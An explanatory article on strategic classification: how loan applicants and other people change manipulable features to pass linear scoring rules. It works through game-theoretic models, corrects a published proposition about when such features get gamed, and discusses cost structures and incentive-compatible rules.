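# Manipulable features in strategic classification: why using them invites gaming, and when to drop them

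## People who change their features to pass a classifier

Strategic classification studies decision rules whose subjects can react to them. Lenders, insurers, universities and welfare offices use formulas to sort people, who care about the result. Anyone who knows which features a formula uses has a reason to change their own. The field lies between machine learning and game theory, and its basic question is how accurate a formula can remain once people change their features in response.

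### A lender's formula

Take an online furniture shop in Germany that ships its goods first and sends the invoice afterwards, so that every order is a small loan. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 of its purchases. A customer who ignores three reminders is in default, and a little under 1% of customers got that far. People like paying this way: 85% of the customers who got the offer of an invoice went on to buy, against 45% of those who did not. (The shop chose whom to make the offer to, so the comparison is only descriptive.)

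The shop refuses to let a customer pay by invoice when it predicts a default risk above 10%, a limit based on its gross margin. It predicts this risk using a credit bureau score and what Berg and colleagues call the digital footprint, which includes the customer's device, her email provider, the time she orders, and whether she types her name and address without capital letters.

Each such recorded attribute is a feature, and a classifier is any rule that turns features into a decision. A linear classifier does this by addition. It multiplies every feature by a fixed number, the weight, and adds the products into a score:

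score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the features, the w's are the weights, and w₀ is a starting value. The classifier accepts people who score at or above the cutoff.

Berg and colleagues fitted weights of this sort to the footprint alone. Their model's score is the log odds of default. If we reverse the signs so that a higher score is better, a 10% default risk corresponds to a score of 2.20, which can serve as the cutoff. The example below scores an imaginary customer first with her usual typing and then with capital letters.

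| | Usual typing | With capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Orders from an Android phone | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| Has a Yahoo e-mail address | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Orders between midnight and 6 a.m. | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Types name or address in lowercase | −0.76 | 0 |
| Score | 1.57 | 2.33 |
| Predicted default risk | 17% | 9% |
| Decision | refused | accepted |

Pressing the shift key gets her the invoice. The shop's real formula also included the bureau score, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not reconstruct an actual decision.

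The 0.76-point deduction for typing in lowercase comes from fitting the model to past orders, with weights chosen to best predict which of those customers paid. Lowercase typists defaulted in 2.14% of cases and everyone else in 0.84%. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the assumption behind this kind of fit, that new cases follow the same distribution as the old data. The weight will be useful next year only if next year's lowercase typists are the same sort of people.

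### The game between lender and customer

Hardt and colleagues replaced that assumption with a game. The lender first publishes a rule. The customer, who knows the rule, then decides whether to change her features, which takes money or effort. Finally, the rule classifies her by the features she presents. The lender's payoff is the share of customers whose classification matches the truth about them before any change. If x is a customer's original features, Δ(x) the features she presents, f the published rule and h(x) the true answer, the lender wants f(Δ(x)) = h(x) as often as possible.

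The customer chooses her best response, the change that gives her the most benefit net of its cost. The manipulation cost is the money, effort or risk that the change requires. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and refusal as −1, so going from refusal to acceptance is worth 2, with costs in the same unit. Someone the rule already accepts changes nothing. Someone it refuses looks for the least costly way over the cutoff, takes it if the cost is below 2, and changes nothing if the cost is above 2. The response range is the set of rejected scores from which getting over the cutoff is worth the cost.

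The customer in the table can raise her score in several ways. Ordering in the evening would raise it to 2.36, using an email address from the German provider Gmx to 2.32, and ordering from a Windows desktop instead of her phone to 2.62. The computer costs hundreds of euros, and setting up the new address takes a few minutes. She chooses to use capitals because that takes almost no effort.

In the United States, some people with poor or short credit records pay a fee to be added to a stranger's old, clean credit card account as an "authorized user", a practice known as piggybacking. An authorized user may use the account without owing the debts on it, and the account's history counts towards that user's own credit score. In *Credit Where None Is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) found that piggybacking can raise a score materially, above all for people with little history of their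 own.

The order of moves matters because it gives customers a fixed target and lets the lender anticipate their response. A lender that commits first can work out how customers would respond to each rule it might publish, then pick the one that does best after they respond. That rule may have a higher cutoff than the one a naive lender would pick to suit last year's customers. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata's 2025 survey of the field, notes that they call the first mover's advantage from announcing its choice "commitment power". If customers had to submit their features before the lender chose a rule, they would have nothing definite to aim at. A lender that keeps refitting its rule to customers' latest behavior is always one step behind, because each new rule prompts a response that its data do not yet contain.

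The weakest assumption in the set-up is that the customer fully knows the rule. Podimata grants that this is far from the truth, because although people do adapt, they seldom know everything that goes into a decision. Lenders cite gaming as a reason to keep their scoring rules secret, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that the rules will stay secret, since they leak, outsiders can often infer them from past decisions, and regulators sometimes insist on disclosure. They do allow that good classification may sometimes require secrecy. The full-knowledge game is probably best read as a worst case, and a lender that means to use the same rule for years has some reason to plan for it.

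### What happens to repayment when a feature changes

A customer who is refused a loan could retype her name, which wouldn't make her more likely to repay, or find a better-paid job, which probably would. In *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and Liu (2020) sort features by how changing them affects the true outcome, which in lending is repayment.

A manipulable feature is one that a person can change without changing the outcome. Letter case and the hour of the order are obvious examples, and Chen and colleagues give social media presence as theirs. Podimata adds the number of credit cards a person holds, since opening another one doesn't make anyone more creditworthy. Changing an improvable feature also changes the outcome. Income is the standard example in lending, and *Equal Improvability* (2022), a study of fairness that uses the same categories,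 lists salary as improvable. Immutable features, such as race or date of birth, are ones a person cannot change. Gaming, or manipulation, means changing manipulable features to get a better decision.

In the original model by Hardt and colleagues, a customer's true outcome depends only on their original features, so every response to the classifier is gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) relaxes this assumption and treats the case in which the same action both raises the score and improves the outcome. The customers' features then change, but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same, so what the lender learned about it still holds. When customers instead game a manipulable feature, that relation no longer holds.

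Deciding which category a real feature belongs in is a hard causal problem, and Chen and colleagues do not try to solve it. When they do not know how changing a feature would affect the outcome, they class that feature as manipulable.

Manipulable features can still predict well. Chen and colleagues attribute the harm to people changing a feature, and say the feature itself "may still be useful for prediction". At the German shop, a model using only the digital footprint could correctly tell a customer who paid from one who defaulted 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the credit bureau score and 73.6% for the two together. A customer could change several of those footprint features in an afternoon. But lenders rarely disclose which features they use, and as long as people have no reason to change how they type, their typing remains informative.

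Suppose the shop published its weights and every customer then used capitals, without becoming any more reliable. The 92% who had always used them, who default at a rate of 0.84%, and the 8% who had not, who default at 2.14%, would form one group with a default rate of 0.94%. Letter case would no longer predict default. Berg and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest that the digital footprint may become a modern version of the expensive suit that people once put on to visit the bank.

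This worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Error before and after the response

If letter case stopped working as a predictor, the shop's records of past orders would not show it. Test error is a rule's error on data from before anyone has responded to the rule, and post-response error is its error afterward. Data scientists routinely report test error, but a lender that publishes its rule makes or loses money depending on post-response error.

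Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 customers apply, of whom 80 would pay and 20 would not, a far higher share of non-payers than the shop really had. The rule accepts 72 of the payers and 4 of the non-payers, so it wrongly refuses 8 people and wrongly accepts 4, a test error of 12%. The shop then publishes the rule, and ten of the refused customers start using capital letters to pass it.

If eight of those ten are non-payers, the rule now wrongly accepts 12 people and wrongly refuses 6, so the post-response error is 18%. But if seven of the ten are payers whom the rule had misjudged, it wrongly accepts 7 and wrongly refuses 1, and the error drops to 8%.

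That count treats both kinds of mistake alike, as Hardt and colleagues do, but the shop might not. At a margin of 10%, one unpaid order wipes out the profit on nine paid ones, so the profit from seven rescued payers would not cover the loss from three new defaulters. Whether gaming has made decisions worse can therefore depend on whether one counts mistakes or profit.

### The claim, and three questions inside it

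Chen and colleagues argue that, in their version of the game, people will find a way to exploit any manipulable feature a classifier uses, so "the only way to avoid any possibility of manipulation" is to leave such features out. They support this with a formal proposition about linear classifiers.

Even if using a feature invites gaming, deciding whether to drop it requires answering three more questions, and their answers may conflict.

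Whether people game a classifier depends on how many of them are close enough to the cutoff to benefit from changing a feature, how much effort or money the change takes, and what they know about the rule. For example, if the rule gives weight to the letter case of a customer's name, a customer just below the cutoff has a reason to retype it. A customer whom the rule already accepts has no such reason, and one who has never heard of the rule cannot respond to it.

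Gaming can make decisions more or less accurate, depending on who crosses the cutoff. In both versions of the 100-customer example, ten people gamed the rule in the same way, but the error rate rose by six percentage points in one version and fell by four in the other.

Dropping the feature prevents people from gaming it, but the rule loses a useful predictor. Suppose that without letter case the shop's test error would be 15% instead of 12%. If nothing else in the rule is manipulable, the error stays at 15% after publication, which is better than 18% but much worse than 8%. Avery and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real credit files. Removing authorized-user accounts from the scoring models would make it pointless for piggybackers to rent them and would change credit scores relatively little, but it might also make the models less predictive.

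## The proof that any weight on a manipulable feature gets exploited

The case for leaving out manipulable features depends on a formula for how a rejected person responds once she knows the rule. Chen and colleagues derive this formula for linear rules under one family of manipulation costs. Their conclusion about manipulable features is broader than the formula supports, though most of it still holds once corrected.

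### What a change costs

To simplify the algebra, we subtract the cutoff from the starting value w₀, so that accepted people score zero or more and rejected people score below zero. The shop's late-night customer, who had 1.57 against a cutoff of 2.20, now scores −0.63. We write g for a rejected person's shortfall, so her g is 0.63.

Let d be the list of changes she makes, where d₁ is the change in the first feature, d₂ the change in the second, and so on. Her score rises by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, or wᵀd. Immutable features add nothing to this sum, so from here on w includes only the weights on features she can change.

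If the features do not affect each other's costs, she pays

cost = √(d₁²/s₁ + d₂²/s₂ + …).

Each s measures how easily a feature can be changed. Changing feature 1 alone by one unit has a cost of 1/√s₁, so changing a feature with s = 4 has half the cost of changing one with s = 1 by the same amount. In general, the cost of a change d is √(dᵀS⁻¹d), where S is a matrix with the s's on its diagonal. The off-diagonal entries describe how changing one feature makes changing another easier or harder. Chen and colleagues require S to be positive definite, which guarantees that every change has a positive cost.

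Under this formula, changing two features together costs less than the sum of the costs of changing each alone. If s = 1 for both features, moving one by 3 and the other by 4 costs 5 rather than 7. The formula also assumes that a person can change each feature by any amount and in either direction. That is roughly true of an account balance but not of letter case, which is all or nothing.

### The best response

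Acceptance is again worth 2 to a rejected person, and she looks for the lowest-cost change that reaches the cutoff. That change lands exactly on the cutoff, because she could scale down any change that overshoots and still be accepted. For example, if she needs 2 more points and plans a change that would bring her 3, she could make two thirds of every planned change and reach the cutoff at two thirds of the cost. Someone unsure of the cutoff might want a margin, but in this model everybody knows the rule. If people really behave like this, scores should cluster right at the cutoff once the lender publishes its rule.

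That leaves the question of which change raises the score by exactly g at the lowest cost. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, answers it. For every possible change d,

wᵀd ≤ √Ω × √(dᵀS⁻¹d), where Ω = wᵀSw.

On the left is the gain in score, and the last factor on the right is the cost. So √Ω is the most score that one unit of cost can buy, and a gain of g must cost at least g/√Ω. She gets that price only if her change is a multiple of Sw, and the multiple that brings a gain of g is g/Ω:

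d = (g/Ω)Sw, at a cost of g/√Ω.

Multiplying by the weights confirms it, since wᵀd = (g/Ω)wᵀSw = g. Chen and colleagues write the shortfall as the negative of the person's score, and they derive the same formula in more steps, using the textbook solution for minimizing a norm under a constraint.

Finally, she compares the cost with the benefit and makes the change if and only if g/√Ω is at most 2. The response range therefore runs from a score of −2√Ω up to the cutoff. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect her response, because doubling every weight, w₀ included, would double both her shortfall and √Ω.

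### Why effort spreads over every weighted feature

When the costs do not interact, Ω is s₁w₁² + s₂w₂² + …, so feature j changes by g·sⱼwⱼ/Ω and contributes a share sⱼwⱼ²/Ω of the gain in score. That share is positive for every feature with nonzero weight.

Suppose two features each have weight 1, s = 1, and a person is 2 points short. If she changes only the first feature, her cost is 2. If she changes the first by 1.9 and the second by 0.1, her cost is √(3.61 + 0.01), or about 1.903. The smaller change in the first feature lowers her cost by 0.1, while the change in the second adds only about 0.003. Her cost is lowest, at about 1.41, when she changes both features by 1.

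The cost of a first step in an unused feature grows with the square of the step's size, while its effect on the score is proportional to its size. So however small the feature's weight, a small enough step is worth taking. The result depends on the cost being squared. If cost were instead proportional to the size of each change and added up across features, a person would put all her effort into whichever feature raised her score most per unit of cost, and she might never touch a manipulable one.

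Chen and colleagues compute such a response for an applicant in a German credit dataset. To get her loan, she clears her one missed payment, has one fewer dependant, and asks for a loan one month shorter and one unit of currency smaller. They class the missed payment and the dependants as improvable, and the length and size of the loan as manipulable. Even though the improvable features account for nearly all of the change needed to get the loan, she still games the manipulable ones a little.

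### The published proposition

In their first proposition, headed "Preventing Manipulation is Hard", Chen and colleagues conclude that if a manipulable feature has a nonzero weight, the best response changes that feature "for almost every x", where x is a person's original features.

In mathematics, "almost every" means that the exceptions have a total probability or volume of zero. Here the exceptions are large groups of people, because neither those the rule already accepts nor those with scores below −2√Ω change their features. Of the 100 invented customers in the previous section, the rule accepted 76, so at most 24 had any reason to respond. The people who do respond have scores in a band just below the cutoff, which can hold most of the applicants or hardly any, depending on the population.

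The proof in the paper's appendix starts with a rejected person, which implicitly excludes accepted people. It then applies the formula for people who move, without checking that the rejected person is close enough to the cutoff to move.

There is also a slip in the algebra. The expression (g/Ω)Sw is the amount by which her features change, but Chen and colleagues use it, with the sign reversed, as the new value of the features, and then subtract the old value to find the change. Leaving the sign aside, someone with two credit cards who opens two more would be counted as having two, and so as not having changed at all. The appendix has to exclude such coincidences, which seems to be the purpose of the words "almost every". No such coincidences arise with the correct subtraction.

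The last line of the proof has another gap, because it shows only that at least one manipulable feature changes, while the proposition is about a particular feature.

These problems are in the third and latest version of the preprint, which Chen and colleagues posted in June 2021. Chen, Wang and Liu (2023) published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *Learning to Incentivize Improvements from Strategic Agents*, with the same abstract but a new title. Chen's doctoral dissertation, *Learning and Socially Responsible Decision-Making with Strategic Feedback* (2024), includes a chapter with the same title as the journal article. The proposition in that chapter still covers "almost every" x, and the proof has the same slip.

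### A corrected statement

Suppose costs have the form √(dᵀS⁻¹d), and changing improvable features makes it neither easier nor harder to change manipulable ones. If any manipulable feature has a nonzero weight, then every rejected person in the response range changes at least one manipulable feature.

The weights on the manipulable features are w_M, and the part of S that concerns those features is S_M. By the formula, a person in the response range changes these features by (g/Ω)S_M w_M, where g and Ω are both positive. If w_M has a nonzero entry, then w_MᵀS_M w_M is positive because S_M is positive definite, so S_M w_M cannot be the zero vector. The person therefore changes at least one manipulable feature.

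By the same algebra, changes to the manipulable features together add (g/Ω)w_MᵀS_M w_M to her score. This amount is positive whenever any manipulable weight is nonzero, so gaming helps her pass. If every manipulable weight is zero, the change is zero and nobody games.

This preserves most of what Chen and colleagues wanted from the proposition. Within their model, leaving out manipulable features removes any possibility of gaming, while any positive weight, however small, leaves it possible. But gaming occurs only if some applicants are in the response range. A lender whose rejected applicants all score far below the cutoff could use a manipulable feature and see no gaming.

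### A feature that has weight and stays put

The corrected statement guarantees only that at least one manipulable feature changes. If the manipulable features also do not interact with each other, S_M is diagonal and each feature moves by g·sⱼwⱼ/Ω, so every one with nonzero weight changes. If they do interact, a feature with nonzero weight can stay unchanged.

Take two manipulable features with

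S_M = [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]]

and weights 0.5 and 1. Multiplying out, S_M w_M has the entries 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 and −0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.75. The person leaves the first feature alone, although the rule rewards it, and uses the second.

With these numbers, raising both features together costs more than it would if the two changes did not interact. Raising either feature by one unit costs 1.15, and raising both costs 2 instead of 1.63. Once she is raising the second feature, gaining a little more score through the first would cost her exactly as much as gaining it by raising the second further, so she has no reason to start raising the first.

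With a weight of 0.6 on the first feature, she would raise it. With a weight of 0.4, she would lower it slightly, because that makes the second feature easier to raise. Chen's dissertation includes a familiar example of lowering a feature that the rule rewards. A rule takes off 10 points for each unit of debt and adds 5 for each unit of savings. A person who has both does best to pay down her debt out of her savings, which reduces a feature with a positive weight. So "almost every weight" would be more accurate, because for a given S_M, only an exact ratio between the weights leaves the first feature unchanged.

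Interactions between features do not make a rule safer in general, either. Chen shows that for any set of costs, some pair of features has an interaction that would lower the cost of the best response for everyone.

The condition that improvable and manipulable features do not interact is needed for the same reason. In the dissertation, Chen extends the best-response formula to costs that link the two kinds of feature, but she keeps them separate for the propositions, which would otherwise fail. Suppose the first feature in the example were manipulable, with weight 0.5, and the second improvable, with weight 1. The arithmetic would be identical, and the person would pass by improvement alone despite the weight on the manipulable feature. If the lender then cut that weight to zero, the person would start to lower the manipulable feature because doing so reduces the cost of improving. This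 is hardly gaming, since it earns no points, but it shows that dropping a feature from a rule does not necessarily stop people from altering it.

### One person under five weights

Whether a positive weight brings any gaming is a separate question from how much it brings. Consider a rule with one improvable feature, with weight 1 and s = 1, and one manipulable feature with s = 5. One unit of improvement costs 1 and one unit of gaming costs 0.45, as Chen and colleagues assume in their simulations. Suppose a person scores −2 and her manipulable feature starts at zero, so the weight on it does not affect her original score. The table shows her best response as the lender lowers the weight on the manipulable feature.

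| Weight on manipulable feature | Ω | Change in improvable feature | Change in manipulable feature | Share of score gain from gaming | Her cost | Lowest score that responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 83% | 0.82 | −4.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.89 | 2.22 | 56% | 1.33 | −3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 4.8% | 1.95 | −2.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.0005 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.05% | 2.00 | −2.00 |
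| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

At equal weights, five sixths of her gain comes from gaming. At a tenth of that weight, she still changes the manipulable feature by almost a full unit, but each unit brings her so little that gaming supplies less than 5% of the gain she needs. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the change in the feature about tenfold and its share of the gain about a hundredfold, since the share depends on the square of the weight. Gaming never stops while the weight is above zero, but it becomes small enough that a lender could reasonably ignore it.

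Down the table, the change in the feature itself first grows, from 1.67 to 2.22, before shrinking, because she needs more of a feature that brings her fewer points. A lender that judged gaming by how far people moved the feature might conclude that halving the weight had made it worse, even though gaming's share of the gain fell from 83% to 56%.

The range of scores at which people respond also narrows as the weight falls. At a weight of 1, responding is worthwhile for people who score as low as −4.90. At a weight of 0.1, the limit is −2.05, close to the −2 that applies when the rule ignores the feature.

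Small weights are not always safe, for two reasons. First, a weight may look small only because of the units. If a lender measures a balance in euros, a weight of 0.001 may have as much influence as a weight of 1 on the same balance in thousands of euros. The value of sw² is the same in either unit, so it is the better quantity to check. Second, small weights add up. Ten manipulable features like this one, with weight 0.1 each, would bring Ω to 1.5, and gaming would supply a third of the gain in score. A hundred of them would affect Ω as much as one feature with weight 1, and gaming would again supply five sixths of the gain.

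Making the feature harder to change has a similar effect to lowering its weight. If a unit of gaming cost 10, ten times as much as a unit of improvement, s would be 0.01. At equal weights the person would still change the manipulable feature, but only by 0.02, and she would get about 1% of her gain from it.

### Improving alone, or improving and gaming

The second proposition by Chen and colleagues compares two people in the same position. One can change only improvable features, and the other can change any feature. They show that if a classifier gives any weight to a manipulable feature, anyone who can pass by improving can also pass when free to game, and some people can pass only if they game.

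The first half is true under any costs, because a person with more options can always ignore the extra ones. The proof shows the stronger result that gaming strictly lowers the cost of passing. Ω is the sum of Ω_I, from the improvable features, and Ω_M, from the manipulable ones. Improvement alone costs g/√Ω_I, while the unrestricted best response costs g/√(Ω_I + Ω_M), which is lower because Ω_M is positive. The slip in the first proof doesn't affect this argument, which uses only the costs and not the new values of the features.

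Chen and colleagues think it natural that gaming should cost less than improvement, as when someone memorizes answers to coding problems instead of learning to code. The proposition holds without that assumption, because even when a unit of gaming costs far more than a unit of improvement, combining improvement with a little gaming costs less than improvement alone. The saving is larger for people with lower gaming costs, and Chen and colleagues use this to derive a further result about groups with unequal costs.

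In the worked case with equal weights, the person at −2 would need 2 units of effort to pass by improvement alone, which is exactly what acceptance is worth to her. Gaming alone would take 0.89, and the best mixture 0.82. For people below −2, improvement alone would take more effort than acceptance is worth. Those between −2 and −4.47 could pass by gaming alone, though a mixture would take less effort, and those between −4.47 and −4.90 can pass only by doing both.

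Whether gaming crowds out honest effort depends on where a person starts. When the rule gives the manipulable feature no weight, the person at −2 raises her improvable feature by 2. When it gives both features equal weight, she raises it by only a third of a unit and covers the rest by gaming, so the lender loses most of the improvement it could have had from her. Someone at −4 would not respond to the rule without the manipulable feature, since passing would cost her 4. Under equal weights, she covers most of the distance by gaming but also raises her improvable feature by two thirds of a unit.

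## Costs and rules under which a manipulable feature is safe

The proof that people exploit any weighted manipulable feature assumes that changing several features together costs less than changing each separately, and that people can move every feature both up and down. If the costs of separate changes add up instead, or if people can change a feature in only one direction, a lender can sometimes use a manipulable feature without anyone gaming it.

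### Fixed prices

Suppose each unit of change in a feature has a fixed price, and a person who changes several features pays the sum:

cost = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …

One unit of cost spent on feature j then raises the score by wⱼ/pⱼ, its weight divided by its price. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) show that anyone who responds to a linear rule puts all her effort into the feature with the highest ratio, which they call the "bang for your buck" principle. If she were spending anything on a feature with a lower ratio, she could reach the cutoff for less by moving that spending to the best feature. When two features tie for the highest, any mixture costs the same. As before, she changes nothing if reaching the cutoff would cost more than acceptance is worth.

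Suppose an improvable feature has weight 1 and costs 1 per unit of change, while a manipulable feature costs 0.2 per unit. One unit of cost raises the score by 1 point through improvement, and by the manipulable feature's weight divided by 0.2 through gaming. Gaming therefore raises the score more for the same cost only if the manipulable feature's weight is above 0.2. The table compares this with the squared costs that Chen and colleagues use, with the same unit cost for each feature on its own.

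| Weight on manipulable feature | Points per unit of cost spent on gaming | Share of score gain from gaming, fixed prices | Share of score gain from gaming, squared costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 100% | 86% |
| 0.21 | 1.05 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 0 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 1% |

When each unit of change has a fixed cost, cutting the manipulable feature's weight from 0.21 to 0.19 makes a person switch entirely from gaming to improving. Someone who scores −2 would stop raising the manipulable feature by 9.5 units, at a cost of 1.90, and would improve by 2 units instead, at a cost of 2. Under squared costs, the same cut barely affects her behavior.

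The two formulas give the same cost for changing one feature and differ only in the cost of changing several. When changes cost money, adding the costs seems the more natural assumption, because someone who rents a place on a stranger's credit card account and also takes a training course pays for both in full. This makes the result of Chen and colleagues less general than it looks.

The threshold of 0.2 assumes that people can improve as much as they need to. Suppose the improvable feature can rise by only 1 unit, the manipulable weight is 0.15, and a person is 1.5 points short. She improves by 1 unit and games for the remaining half point, at a total cost of 1.67. Costs may also differ between people, as they do between the two groups that Hu and colleagues study. If some people can game at a cost of 0.1 per unit, a weight of 0.15 is safe for everyone else but not for them.

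In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), some people who could guarantee acceptance by improving instead try gaming, which costs less but may fail. Whether a person improves or games then depends on her distance from the cutoff as well as on the costs of improving and gaming.

A safe weight may also differ from the weight that predicts best. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) assumes fixed prices and a linear rule that correctly separates qualified from unqualified people before anyone responds. If an improvable feature has the highest ratio of weight to price in that rule, the lender can publish the rule unchanged, and everyone who responds to it becomes qualified. If a manipulable feature has the highest ratio, the lender can keep its decisions accurate by raising the cutoff, but may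 miss the chance to get people to improve.

Ahmadi and colleagues show that finding a rule that accepts as many qualified people as possible and no unqualified ones is NP-hard when the rule may take any form, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. For linear rules with one gameable and one improvable feature, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives algorithms that maximize correct acceptances while allowing few or no wrong ones.

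### When people have no way to improve

When each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change, a low weight on the manipulable feature is safe because improvement raises an applicant's score more per unit of cost than gaming does. But if all the other features in the rule are immutable, or improving them takes longer than the applicant can wait, the manipulable feature has the highest ratio of weight to cost at any positive weight, and everyone who responds does so entirely by gaming.

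Lowering the weight still shortens the response range, as it does under squared costs. With acceptance worth 2 and a price of 0.2, people who score as low as −1 respond at a weight of 0.1. At a weight of 0.01 the range is a tenth of a point, and it disappears only when the weight is zero.

A rule that used only features like letter case and the hour of the order, from the German shop's digital footprint, would be such a case. Chen and colleagues' conclusion also holds for that kind of rule under fixed prices.

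### Documents that people can hide but not forge

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, describe a financial institution that asks customers to prove their savings with a bank statement. A customer can make her balance look smaller by moving money to another account before the statement date, but Zhang and Conitzer assume that she cannot make it look larger.

A customer's savings balance is manipulable because she can hide money, but it is a safe feature when the rule rewards high balances, since she can only lower it. A lender that wants the savings as collateral uses such a rule, so no customer has a reason to hide money. If a charity uses the balance to find people with low savings, everyone who wants the help can hide money, and the selection becomes meaningless.

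*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to missing information. In its main example, a college asks applicants for a score from at least one admission test, the SAT or the ACT. An applicant who has taken both can withhold the worse score, and the college cannot tell her from someone who took only one test. If every applicant had both scores, the college could reject anyone who withheld one.

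Suppose each score is either high or low. The college would like to accept applicants who took only the ACT and did well, and to refuse those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. But the second group can leave out their SAT scores and look exactly like the first, so the college must accept both groups or neither. With the probabilities that Krishnaswamy and colleagues chose, refusing both produces fewer errors. The resulting rule ignores the ACT and accepts exactly the applicants who show a high SAT score, so it refuses honest applicants who took only the ACT and did well.

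A linear rule is safe against withheld features if every feature is coded as zero or more, missing information counts as zero, and no weight is negative. Withholding feature j then subtracts its weight times its value, wⱼxⱼ, from the score, which can never raise it. Krishnaswamy and colleagues build this into logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear rule, by resetting any negative weight to zero after each fitting step.

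A lender can still use information that counts against people if it reverses the scale. Suppose a credit record shows between zero and five missed payments. Deducting a point for each one would encourage people with bad records to withhold them. The lender can instead give five points for a clean record and one point fewer for each missed payment. Someone with five missed payments then gets zero, the same as someone who submits no record, so nobody gains by withholding a record. This works as long as nobody can forge one.

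To measure how much the safeguard reduces accuracy, Krishnaswamy and colleagues used credit data from four countries, balanced so that guessing would be right about half the time. They deleted some entries at random to represent honest gaps. On the Polish data, with a fifth of the entries missing and numerical features split into ranges, ordinary logistic regression was right 78.3% of the time if people reported everything they had, but only 50.3% if they withheld information strategically. Logistic regression with no negative weights was right 77.3% of the time in both cases.

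Banning negative weights worked badly on the Taiwanese data when the model used only four features and did not split them into ranges. Its accuracy was 49.9%, while the ordinary method reached 61.8% even when applicants strategically withheld data. Splitting the features into ranges, each with its own weight, raised accuracy under the ban to 64.6%. The ban can therefore discard most of the useful information if the lender codes its features poorly.

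### A test for any rule

Zhang and Conitzer represent each possible set of features as a point. They draw an arrow from x to x′ if someone whose true features are x can present x′ instead and acceptance would be worth the cost. The true outcome still depends on x, so every arrow represents gaming.

A classifier is incentive-compatible if nobody gains by changing her features. This holds exactly when, for every arrow from x to x′, the classifier accepts x whenever it accepts x′.

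Suppose the condition fails for some arrow, so that the classifier accepts x′ but refuses x. A person at x can then gain by presenting x′, so the classifier is not incentive-compatible. Now suppose the condition holds for every arrow. An accepted person has nothing to gain, and a refused person at x could gain only by following an arrow to an accepted point. No such arrow exists, because the classifier would then have to accept x as well. If she can make several changes in a row and the last point is accepted, the condition requires the point before it to be accepted too, and so on back to x.

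The proof assumes that acceptance is worth the cost of every change an arrow represents. If some changes cost more than that, the condition still rules out gaming, but it is stricter than necessary. A lender could safely refuse the point where such an arrow starts and accept the point where it ends, because nobody would make that change.

A low weight on the manipulable feature fails this test under fixed prices. A person just below the cutoff could gain by gaming and refrains only because improving costs less, so she would game if she lost the chance to improve.

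In the savings example, customers can present any balance below their true one. To pass the test, a classifier that accepts a balance of 1,000 euros must therefore also accept every higher balance, so it can set a minimum balance but not a maximum.

Sometimes a lender can rule out gaming without changing any decisions. It can replace any rule f with a rule f′ that accepts everyone who could have gotten accepted under f, by gaming if necessary. Everyone then gets the same decision as before without having to game.

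For f′ to be incentive-compatible, changes must chain, meaning that if there are arrows from x to x′ and from x′ to x″, there is also an arrow from x to x″. Suppose there is an arrow from x to x′ and f′ accepts x′. Then f accepts either x′ or some x″ that a person at x′ can present. Because changes chain, a person at x can present that point too, so f′ accepts x. Economists call this the revelation principle, and Zhang and Conitzer prove that it holds for every classifier if and only if changes chain.

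Someone who can leave out one document and then another can leave out both, so withholding documents is a kind of manipulation that chains. Changes that cost money or effort often don't chain. If two changes cost 1.5 each, either one alone is worth making for an acceptance worth 2, but together they cost 3, which is more than the acceptance is worth. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) cites work by Kephart and Conitzer and by Severinov and Tam on the conditions that reporting costs must meet for nothing to be lost by using truthful rules.

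Chaining also affects how hard it is to find the best rule. When applicants can only withhold information and the lender knows how common each set of features is, Krishnaswamy and colleagues can compute the most accurate rule efficiently. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that finding the best rule is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even with only two possible decisions.

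### Learning from people who have not yet responded

The usual way to fit a classifier is to pick the rule with the fewest errors on past data. Zhang and Conitzer use a three-point example to show how badly this can go. In a lending version of this example, suppose half of the applicants have no references and would default, and half have one reference and would repay. Each applicant can invent one reference, but the loan isn't worth inventing two.

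On past data, requiring one reference produces no errors. Once the lender publishes that rule, every defaulter invents a reference and the lender accepts everyone, so half its decisions are wrong. Requiring two references would produce no errors, because the people who would repay could each invent a second one, while the defaulters could get only one. Ordinary error minimization would never choose that rule, because nobody in the past data has two references, so the rule would seem to refuse every good applicant.

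Zhang and Conitzer's remedy is to work out what every past applicant would have presented in response to each candidate rule, then count the errors the rule would make on those responses. This requires knowing what each applicant could have presented, and having records from people who had not yet adapted to a rule.

How much data the method needs depends on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that a family of rules can divide into accepted and refused in every possible way. To get within ε of the family's lowest error with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to

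(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

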